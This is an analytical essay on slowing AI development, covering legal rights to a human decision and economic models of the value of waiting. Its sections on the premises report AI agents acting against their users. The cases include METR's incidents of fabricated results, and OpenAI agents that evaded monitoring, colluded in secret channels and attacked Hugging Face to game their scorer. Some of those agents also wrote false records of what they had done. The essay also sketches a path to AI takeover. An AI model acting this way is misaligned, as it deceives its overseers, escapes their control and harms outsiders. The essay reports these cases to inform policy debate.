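Maven, a US military system built by the software company Palantir, uses AI to combine intelligence from many sources and help officers find and choose targets. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

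That is about one target every 86 seconds. The figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single target, because many teams work at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war. At that rate, knowing that a human must approve each strike tells us little unless we also know how many people were approving strikes and what they could check. The Pentagon regards that speed as an advantage.

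One strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press accounts citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Palantir's Maven system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that he had said a human makes the final decision.

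These statements can be reconciled. If an old record still listed the building as a military site, Maven could have processed it as designed, and an analyst working without AI could have made the same mistake from the same record. But AI may also have contributed by raising the pace until nobody had time to compare the record with a recent image, and Palantir's statement would not rule that out. Amodei's remark about the final decision also does not show that the person who made it could realistically have refused.

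It is not publicly known whether Maven or a person first proposed the school as a target, whether Claude handled any information about it, or what the approving officer saw. The system's logs, the date of the images used, and the time between proposal and approval could narrow the dispute. Until the Pentagon publishes such details, Minab is weak evidence that AI chose a wrong target. It is better evidence of the stakes, because the victims of an air strike can't contest it and nobody can reverse it, so preventing a wrongful strike depends on someone having the power to refuse it beforehand.

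### Legal rights to a human decision

European law has the most developed rules on automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to health data.

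Because the article covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, a company could add a person who approves everything and argue that it no longer applies. European data protection authorities reject this argument. Their guidance requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that calculating a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning could extend to an insurer whose staff nearly always follow an algorithm.

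In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. The new text would list the conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that a company can rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. Critics see this as a weaker right, but people subject to these decisions could still ask for human intervention and contest the outcome.

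The United Kingdom has already relaxed its version of the rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on these decisions took effect in February 2026, generally permits significant decisions without human involvement as long as the organisation informs people about the decision, lets them respond to and contest it, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a decision reviewed for only 1.2 seconds, as at Cigna, would probably count as solely automated.

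Both laws mainly help people after the decision. That works reasonably well for someone refused a loan, but less well for a patient whose condition gets worse during the appeal.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override the system's output, and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

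These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A public scheme like WISeR would fall under the earlier date. A European counterpart of Nolla's service would probably count as a medical device and fall under the later one. The duties may not cover private insurers' refusals at all, because the Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but not claims. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so Article 14 would not apply to a European equivalent of Maven.

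## The argument for slowing down

EU legislators postponed the AI Act's oversight duties while organisations kept adopting the systems those duties will cover. Supporters of pacing see the same mismatch across AI as a whole. Their argument has four premises:

- **P1.** Capability and delegation are growing faster than the means of checking them.
- **P2.** The harm that a failure can do grows with capability and scale.
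- **P3.** Some of that harm is irreversible.
- **P4.** Developers and governments would use the time gained to reduce the risk.

If all four premises are true, slowing down would make AI safer, though its harms might still outweigh its benefits. P4 matters most, because a delay only postpones the problem if nobody uses the extra time. Without P3, the case is weaker but still holds, since people also have reason to avoid harm they can repair.

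Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is the fullest statement of the argument from inside the industry. It relies on something close to all four premises, though it doesn't set them out in a numbered list.

### Why 2026 and not 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It asked developers to pause training of models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for six months. The institute stressed in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the letter did not ask for a halt to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market. No leading developer paused. By September the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, and the institute reported in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023)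 that prominent signatories were now calling for regulation.

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have done much with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or cheating. Research on alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong.

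This is a fair point about laboratory research, but governments could have used the time in 2023 to decide who would inspect AI companies or to write rules for reporting incidents. Neither task required a model that could deceive anyone. Amodei himself lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing in 2026, and that benefit was also available in 2023.

In January 2026, Amodei published the essay "The Adolescence of Technology". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. The essay did not recommend a substantial slowdown, which Amodei then considered untenable. He gives two reasons for changing his mind by September. AI had begun to speed up its own development "drastically" since about the summer, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company.

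### P1: the checks are falling behind

Human review of ordinary software work has thinned as output has grown. The problem is harder for AI developers, because their strongest models work inside the company before outsiders have seen them. In May 2026, METR published a risk report that drew on internal models and private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by making up results and covering their tracks. This count doesn't show whether the problem is growing, because it isn't a rate and because companies that look harder will find more incidents.

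Better evidence is that a leading developer's monitoring missed serious misbehaviour for about two months. Torreggiani and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's own account, agents at the company first opened unauthorised communication channels in May. OpenAI did not detect the activity until mid-July, after the victim of the resulting attack had disclosed the breach.

Developers also cannot make up for weak monitoring by inspecting the model itself. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, highlights Amodei's admission that researchers still understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

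However, AI can also improve the checks. In his November follow-up, Amodei argues that the same systems will probably be among the best defences against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the automated check did far better than people. If checking improves as quickly as everything else, P1 is false.

Automated checks are most reliable when the agent isn't trying to defeat them. In July, OpenAI's agents spent much of their effort on fooling the program that scored them. An automated check for dangerous commands is more likely to work if the agent has only misunderstood its instructions. P1 therefore looks well supported for research inside AI companies, but less so for everyday coding, where automated checks may be catching up. Nobody measures checking and capability in the same units, so whether one is improving faster than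 the other remains a judgement in both cases.

Some people doubt the other half of P1, that capability will keep growing as the forecasts suggest. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls the claim that AI is likely to become smarter than humans by 2030 "completely baseless". She argues that such forecasts assume AI will soon build better AI, but that nobody can list the operations this would take, because people don't know how to build such a machine either. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) replies that this reasoning would wrongly rule out expecting any invention before knowing how to make it.

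Häggström's reply removes a reason to doubt the forecasts but doesn't show that they are right. Some direct evidence also counts against Hattiangadi's argument. In Anthropic's April project, agents outperformed two human researchers with experiments that no person had designed for them, so machines can evidently find methods that people haven't specified. P1 can hold even if AI doesn't become smarter than people, as long as its ability to act improves faster than people's ability to check it.

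### P2: harm grows with capability and scale

In July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. The company then asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July.

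Two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Cotra, gave a personal account of the findings in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

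The agents already had a way to cheat on their test and were worried that the automated scorer would notice. Cotra had expected to find that they were trying to steal the answers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn more about the scorer. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained false records of what an agent had done. Torreggiani and colleagues note that METR also found that some agents recognised their actions as unethical and carried on.

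The incident fairly directly supports the part of P2 about scale. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the agents coordinated to pursue goals that none of them could have achieved alone. A safety test that examines one agent at a time could completely miss such coordination.

The part about capability needs more argument, because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei concedes this, but asks what a more capable group with the same aims would have done. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, or by September 2027 at the latest, such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't show how he arrived at the time frame or the damage estimate.

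We can infer little from the low damage about what the agents could have done, because they were not trying to cause damage. They got past weak defenses, which does not show that they could have got past stronger ones. The incident is good evidence that agents will attack outsiders when it helps them with a task, and that one company failed to contain them. The harm a more capable group could do has to be estimated separately, and it depends on how much defenders would have improved by then.

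Six months before the July incident, the typical publicly known case of cheating involved a single agent that altered a test or looked up the answers. Compared with that, the incident seemed to Cotra to be more than halfway to a "full-blown AI takeover", though this is an impression with no scale behind it. Cotra describes a path in which agents maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, bring later models into the group and weaken the systems meant to detect them, while the company hands over more and more of its work. Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months. Cotra calls the later steps only "plausible", and they require the company to keep missing what is happening, so the case for P2 here depends heavily on P1.

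The attack could be seen more simply as a containment problem at OpenAI. One reader of Cotra's post asked why the company couldn't run such tests on machines with no connection to the internet or to each other. Better isolation would probably have prevented this attack without slowing anyone's research much, but it doesn't help with agents in ordinary use, many of which need the internet to do their jobs. Other companies have had the problem too. Torreggiani and colleagues list similar break-ins by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta during security tests, as well as an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government Medicare portal in June.

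Another objection is that better models make fewer mistakes, so harm might fall as capability rises. This may well be true for routine errors, but P2 is about how much damage one failure can do. That can grow while failures become rarer, so a falling error rate is not enough to refute P2. Suppose a new model fails a tenth as often as the old one, but its failures do 100 times as much damage on average. The expected damage per task is then ten times higher. If people also give the new model 20 times as many tasks, total expected damage is 200 times higher.

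### P3: some of the harm is irreversible

A modest version of P3 is obviously true. Nobody can take back leaked medical records or bring back the victims of a wrongful air strike. The controversial version is that AI could kill everyone or leave people permanently unable to control what happens to them.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, makes the controversial version of the argument for slowing down. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and left the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He later told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future", as quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The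 Frontier*.

In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) explains that Coxon considered his former employers' safety work inadequate for the pressure it is under. Coxon did not accuse them of faking it. Researchers see the dangers and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also thinks private companies should not make this decision on their own.

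Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...".

These statements are strong evidence about the state of the research, since Hubinger is responsible for the work that he describes as lacking a plan. They are much weaker evidence for the 10% probability, which is one person's estimate and can't be calibrated against any record of past human extinctions. Sceptics suspect that AI companies advertise the danger to make their products seem powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", and someone who leaves the industry has less to gain from such a stunt than someone about to sell shares.

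Even a much lower probability could matter a great deal if the harm is permanent. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. For a passenger with 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death means losing almost five months of life on average, so the offer is absurd.

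But the benefits of AI are worth far more than five minutes. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Deaths that AI would have prevented without a delay are irreversible too. Both delaying and not delaying could cause irreversible losses, so P3 doesn't settle the matter by itself.

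If people slow down and later find that the danger was exaggerated, they will have lost the benefits of those years but can speed up again, whereas they would have no second attempt if going too fast led to catastrophe. This favours caution when a short delay would substantially reduce the risk of catastrophe, but not when it would make hardly any difference.

### P4: the extra time would reduce the risk

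Amodei writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", if developers use that time to advance alignment. He doesn't say how large the risk is now or how far it would fall, although his November essay adds that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland disagrees with Amodei's claim and thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up the safety research. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

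The two positions are more similar than they sound, and a simple calculation shows where they differ. Suppose dangerous capabilities are two years away, and nobody knows how long the necessary safety work will take. The table gives the chance of finishing the work in time under two assumptions about it.

| How long the safety work takes | No slowdown | Two extra years |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 1 to 5 years, all equally likely | 25% | 75% |
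| Anywhere from 1 to 11 years, all equally likely | 10% | 30% |

Under the first assumption, two years make an enormous difference, as Amodei expects. Under the second, they triple the chance of success but still leave a 70% chance of being unprepared, which is not very small. The extra time is worth having even in that case, so Lifland's objection is a reason to slow down for longer and does not refute P4.

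Amodei's comparison with bacteria is more awkward for his own position. If experiments on 2023 models could teach researchers almost nothing about the agents of 2026, experiments on today's agents may teach them little about superintelligence. Amodei can answer that current models already deceive, cheat and cooperate against instructions, so researchers can now study the relevant behaviour, which is a real improvement on 2023. But a method that stops today's agents from cheating may fail on a system much better at hiding it, and researchers may not find out until they have built one.

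It is also unclear who would use the extra time, and for what. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that Amodei is very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". A developer in that position might spend a slower year on safety research, or on products and preparation for the next training run.

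Amodei answers that coordination removes much of the temptation. If every leading developer slows down together, none has to give up its commercial position to do the safety work. This makes it easier for companies to use the time well, but it doesn't ensure that they will. P4 would be more convincing if developers announced in advance which safety questions they intended to answer, and outside evaluators then checked whether staff and computing power had moved to those questions.

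### Slowing down or stopping

Häggström accepts most of this reasoning but concludes that pacing is far too little. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. If six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, such waiting periods would delay it by 84 days in total. Häggström calls even that optimistic, because there may be fewer than six generations left.

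Häggström's main argument is moral. Amodei would like longer waiting periods but won't adopt them without guarantees that OpenAI and others will do the same. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid doing so. This aligns him with a position called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against SURA, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have criticised his argument.

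Häggström's principle is hard to dispute as he states it. A company that knew its work would end the world should stop, whatever its rivals did. But Amodei doesn't believe that Anthropic is on such a course. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks AI can be built safely, and he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

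Hubinger's estimate falls in the large gap between these two positions. Someone who sees a 10% chance of human extinction can still believe that AI can be built safely, since they think extinction is unlikely. But 10% is ten times the risk that Häggström's taxi passenger refused. Amodei's promise to stop would be much more informative if he said what level of risk would make him stop.

If one company stopped alone and its rivals kept going at the same speed, the world would gain little time, though the shock of a leading company shutting down its research might persuade governments to act. The "raise awareness" half of SURA depends on that hope. Coxon's resignation is a small example of how it might work. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and promised legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon's announcement,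 but it may have been in preparation for some time, so the timing is only weak evidence that the resignation prompted it.

P1 to P4 aren't enough to choose between slowing and stopping. The choice depends mostly on how long the safety work will take and whether researchers need new, more capable models to do it. Someone who expects the work to take 20 years and thinks today's models are good enough to study has little reason to train more capable ones.

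### A case that doesn't depend on catastrophe

People who think talk of extinction is far-fetched, or who have no idea how likely it is, can still support pacing for ordinary AI tools on the grounds that people need time to notice mistakes, keep their skills and change jobs. This narrower argument is about how fast organisations hand work over to AI, and gives no direct reason to slow the training of new models.

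The clearest argument for slowing down is that mistakes harm fewer people before they are fixed. Suppose a faulty AI service harms one in 1,000 new users. It takes five cases before anyone recognises the pattern, and another four weeks to trace and fix the fault. If the service gains 1,000 users a week, it harms about nine people, five before the pattern is recognised and four during the repair. If it gains 100,000 users a week, the first five cases appear within hours, but about 400 more people are harmed before the fix is ready.

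AI also changes how mistakes are distributed. If 1,000 clinics each have a doctor with a 1% chance of misreading a new guideline, ten clinics get it wrong on average, and the other 990 provide a comparison that may reveal the error. If all the clinics instead rely on one AI system with the same 1% chance of misreading it, there is a 1% chance that every clinic gets it wrong. The average is still ten, but if the system makes the mistake, no clinic is left to provide a comparison.

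One correction to the AI also fixes the mistake at all 1,000 clinics at once, whereas ten mistaken doctors each have to learn better. Over several years, that advantage may outweigh the risk, but it only begins once somebody has found the mistake. A clinic network could keep some of its sites on the old method for the first few months. This would let it compare the two methods and would delay the benefits for only some of its patients.

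The argument from lost skills is less certain. Shen and Tamkin's experiment involved only 52 developers and doesn't establish that a whole profession is losing its abilities. If AI does erode a skill, introducing it slowly may only slow the loss. To preserve the skill, a hospital or software company would have to use the extra time, for example by having junior staff do some of the work by hand. The reason to move gradually is that skills take longer to rebuild than to abandon. An employer that stops training people for five years can start again, but it would need years to replace the experience they missed.

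The pace of change also affects how many workers are displaced. Suppose AI halves the number of people needed in an occupation, and 4% of its workers retire or move on each year. If employers hire nobody new, the workforce takes about 17 years to halve without dismissals. If the change takes three years instead, ordinary departures cover less than a quarter of the reduction, and employers have to dismiss nearly four in ten of the original workers or move them to other work. Employers may also want more of the work once it is cheaper, so the number of jobs might not fall by half at all. A slower change would give everyone a chance to find out which was happening before workers sold their houses or retrained for the wrong job.

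The people who decide how fast to deploy AI are often not the ones harmed by the resulting mistakes. Torreggiani and colleagues compare AI with social media, where platforms raced to gain users while, according to internal documents now surfacing in court, companies knew that their products were damaging young people. Juries did not return landmark verdicts against Meta and YouTube until 2026. The comparison is imperfect, because a firm that buys a bad AI tool may suffer directly and so has a reason to be careful. But a patient doesn't choose the clinic's software, and a bookkeeper rarely decides when the firm automates its accounts. When most of the harm falls on other people, an employer or software company is likely to move faster than those people would have chosen.

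## What waiting costs and what it teaches

A clinic that holds back a useful AI system for a year protects its patients from the system's unknown faults but also denies them its benefits. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends partly on how likely the clinic is to discover the faults by waiting.

### A simple model of waiting

Suppose a company can launch a system now or in a year. Waiting forgoes a benefit *b*. With probability *p*, the system has a hidden fault that would cause a net irreversible loss *L*. If there is a fault, the year of waiting reveals it in time with probability *q*. Waiting then pays roughly when

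*p* × *q* × *L* > *b*

Suppose *b* = 100, *p* = 0.05 and *L* = 6,000. If *q* is 0.5, waiting prevents an expected loss of 150, which is more than the 100 it costs. If *q* is 0.2, it prevents an expected loss of only 60, so the company should launch now. Waiting breaks even when *q*, the chance of finding the fault, is one in three.

The system is equally dangerous in both cases, so the danger alone can't justify the delay. The justification also depends on what we would learn by waiting. Anyone who proposes waiting a year should be able to say which tests will happen in that year and why they would probably expose the fault.

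The company can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop waiting. If *q* is 0.5 and the first year's tests find no fault, the chance of a fault falls from 5% to about 2.6%. A second year of equally good tests would prevent an expected loss of about 77, so the company should now launch.

The model leaves out a lot. Researchers could use the year to repair faults as well as find them. False alarms could keep a good system off the market. The people who lose the benefits may not be the ones the delay protects, and competitors may not wait. The model also allows only a launch for everyone or for no one, and it doesn't account for learning from use.

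### Learning that comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will lead to a disaster, such as widespread misuse. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. If one does happen, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become.

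A sector should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. The sectors with the least potential damage go first, and the others follow as confidence grows. In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be stuck with it, with damage of one to five times their output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology's growth rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the old one's, and almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points higher.

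If the potential damage is large, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. The potential damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay sacrifices a smaller share of it. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

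The 40 years depend on the example's assumptions and are not a timetable for AI. Learning is very slow in the example. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one has fallen only from 20% to about 8%. The two technologies also start out equally good, so waiting sacrifices almost nothing at first. According to the paper's formula, no sector should switch for about 18 years in the slower-growing case. If a disaster took two years on average to appear instead of 20, the same formula would give full adoption in about 12 years. AI is already much better than the older methods for some tasks, so early delay sacrifices more than it does in the example.

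The more robust finding is that private firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on this with a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors adopt freely but makes high-risk sectors wait until a set date. The regulator needs some idea of which sectors are dangerous, but doesn't need to know the exact size of the damage.

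All of this assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, regardless of how many use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. They leave learning from early adoption to future work.

### Learning that comes from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes the opposite, that nobody learns about the harm unless people use the technology. The more they use it, the more likely they are to find out.

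Suppose full use of an AI system brings a benefit of 100 in each of two periods, with a 35% chance that it also causes damage of 300 per period. On average, the first period brings a loss of 5. If there were nothing to learn, nobody should adopt the system. But in Gans's model, full use in the first period reveals for certain whether the system is harmful. If people can then drop a harmful system and keep a good one, the second period is worth 65 on average, for a total gain of 60. People should therefore try the system even though they expect a loss at first, because they would learn nothing by waiting.

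If adoption is irreversible, using the system fully from the start loses 5 in each period, or 10 in total. Starting at a little under half of full use instead brings an expected gain of about 10, because it has a fair chance of revealing the harm while more than half of the potential users are still uncommitted. So when adoption is irreversible, learning by use can make an optimist more cautious and a pessimist more willing to begin.

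Which assumption is better depends on the harm. Gans thinks testing away from the market works well when the test conditions resemble real use, as with medicines or building materials. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. In schools, for example, generative AI may make students' work harder to assess, but over time it may also give them new, personalised ways to learn. A short test could detect the first effect and miss the second. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* also includes misinformation and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

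People can sometimes learn from real cases while still making the decisions themselves. Physicians in Utah's renewals pilot noticed the problem of missing information while they were still approving every renewal. An arrangement like this can expose many practical faults before they reach a patient, but it can't show what physicians will do once they are used to the AI being right, or how patients will behave when no physician is involved.

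People learn from using an AI system only if someone records the results, compares them with what would have happened otherwise, and is willing to withdraw the system. A company that deploys an agent everywhere without recording the agent's mistakes takes the risk but learns little.

### When a small trial beats both

Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage. The simple model of waiting shows when such experiments are better than launching at once or waiting.

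Suppose the company gives the system to 5% of its users for a year. It forgoes 95 of the 100 in benefits. If the trial reveals the fault, the company can prevent 95% of the loss, because the other 5% has already happened. With a 50% chance of finding the fault, the trial is worth 0.95 × (150 − 100), or 47.5 more than an immediate launch.

The table compares waiting with running a trial under different assumptions, with *p*, *L* and *b* as before. The values are relative to launching for everyone now.

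| Chance that waiting reveals the fault | Chance that a trial reveals it | Does the harm stay within the trial? | Value of waiting | Value of a trial | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | Yes | −40 | +47.5 | Trial |
| 50% | 50% | Yes | +50 | +47.5 | Wait |
| 20% | 20% | Yes | −40 | −38 | Launch now |
| 50% | 50% | No | +50 | −95 | Wait |

A trial is the better choice when real use reveals much more than laboratory tests and the harm stays small. Under the last row's assumption, even a small trial of a faulty system causes the full loss, so finding the fault comes too late to prevent it. Having few users doesn't guarantee that the harm will be small. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test at OpenAI, before any customer was involved.

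The trial must also be large enough to reveal the fault. A small trial can easily miss a rare fault, as with Utah's first 500 acne patients, or one that appears only when thousands of agents interact. Gans assumes that the chance of detecting harm rises in proportion to use. If that were true here, a 5% trial would have only a 5% chance of finding the fault and wouldn't be worth running.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model how quickly to expand a technology after a successful trial, when people learn both from use and from the passage of time. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator about the danger, but may care less about the harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can get the best worst-case result with an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up the technology at each date and changes as evidence comes in. The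 cap restrains a reckless firm but still lets a firm with private bad news go slower. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the rule halfway through.

Utah's staged acne pilot works similarly, since the AI gets more freedom only after it meets set conditions. The theorem doesn't determine how strict those conditions should be. It also assumes that a regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the cap, which is easier with a licensed prescription service than with a coding agent on someone's laptop.

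### Time for displaced workers

Even if an AI system works perfectly, it may be better to introduce it gradually, because the people it displaces need time to find other work. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models an economy in which new technology takes over some jobs and the displaced workers move to other jobs only slowly. Everyone is better off in the long run, but the displaced workers first have lower incomes for years.

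Lehr and Restrepo apply the model to routine jobs in the United States. They estimate that only 2.7% of affected workers moved to unaffected work each year. Affected workers' incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000. The best policy in the model would have been a tax of 7.5% to 10% on automation technology from 1985 to 1995, gradually phased out afterwards. The tax would have kept wages in the affected jobs higher while most of the workers were still in them, and eliminated their overall losses. If the tax makes people less eager to move, the government should phase it out sooner.

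However, the model gives little support for slowing the technology itself. A small tax deters automation only where a machine is barely cheaper than a worker, so the economy loses little output, and the government can distribute the revenue. Slower technological progress also deprives firms of the machines that would have saved them the most, and it raises no revenue. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that slower progress would have brought no overall gain even without the tax. With the best tax in place, faster progress is always an improvement.

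This is a strong argument for treating adoption and capability separately, but only where the harm is lost income. The model does not include accidents or catastrophic risks, which could justify slowing capability as well. The tax is also a second-best solution. If the government could identify displaced workers and pay them directly, it would have no reason to discourage automation, but it is often hard to tell whether someone lost a job to technology or for another reason.

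Other economists find that the market automates too quickly even if the government doesn't care about inequality. In Beraja and Zorzi (2023), this happens because displaced workers need income most in the early years, and firms don't value those years in the same way. *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026) adds that firms ignore the crowding they cause when many people need retraining at once, and ignore the fact that some workers leave the labour market for good. The best speed of adoption in that model is slower than the market's, but it rises with the capacity to retrain people. A government that wants the benefits of AI sooner could therefore start by paying for more training places.

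### When delay costs lives

A year's delay to most office software means lost money and convenience, but in medicine it can mean lost lives. This is central to the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) about AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. Bostrom compares building it to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal condition.

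The simplest version of the argument compares life expectancies. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, but would have 1,400 if AI reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. An immediate launch would then increase average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33%. The argument therefore relies heavily on extremely long lives, but by the same reasoning even a modest extension would justify a risk most people would find shocking.

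This comparison only shows whether launching now is better than never launching. In practice, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates how long they should wait:

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
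| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The reductions are proportional, so a 10% reduction over one year lowers a 20% risk to 18%. Waiting achieves little when safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast. The longest waits are for high initial risks that fall slowly but steadily.

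These results probably overstate the cost of a short delay. To give people an average of 40 more years, the model assumes that one in 40, or 2.5%, of those alive die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Most people's risk of death is concentrated late in life, so a delay of a few years costs far fewer lives than in the model. In the model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

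(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. For a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's numbers put this point at about 19%, after eight months. With a death rate of 0.75%, it is about 6%, which takes around 11 years to reach. The wait would be somewhat shorter in reality, because the people alive today will die at higher rates as they age.

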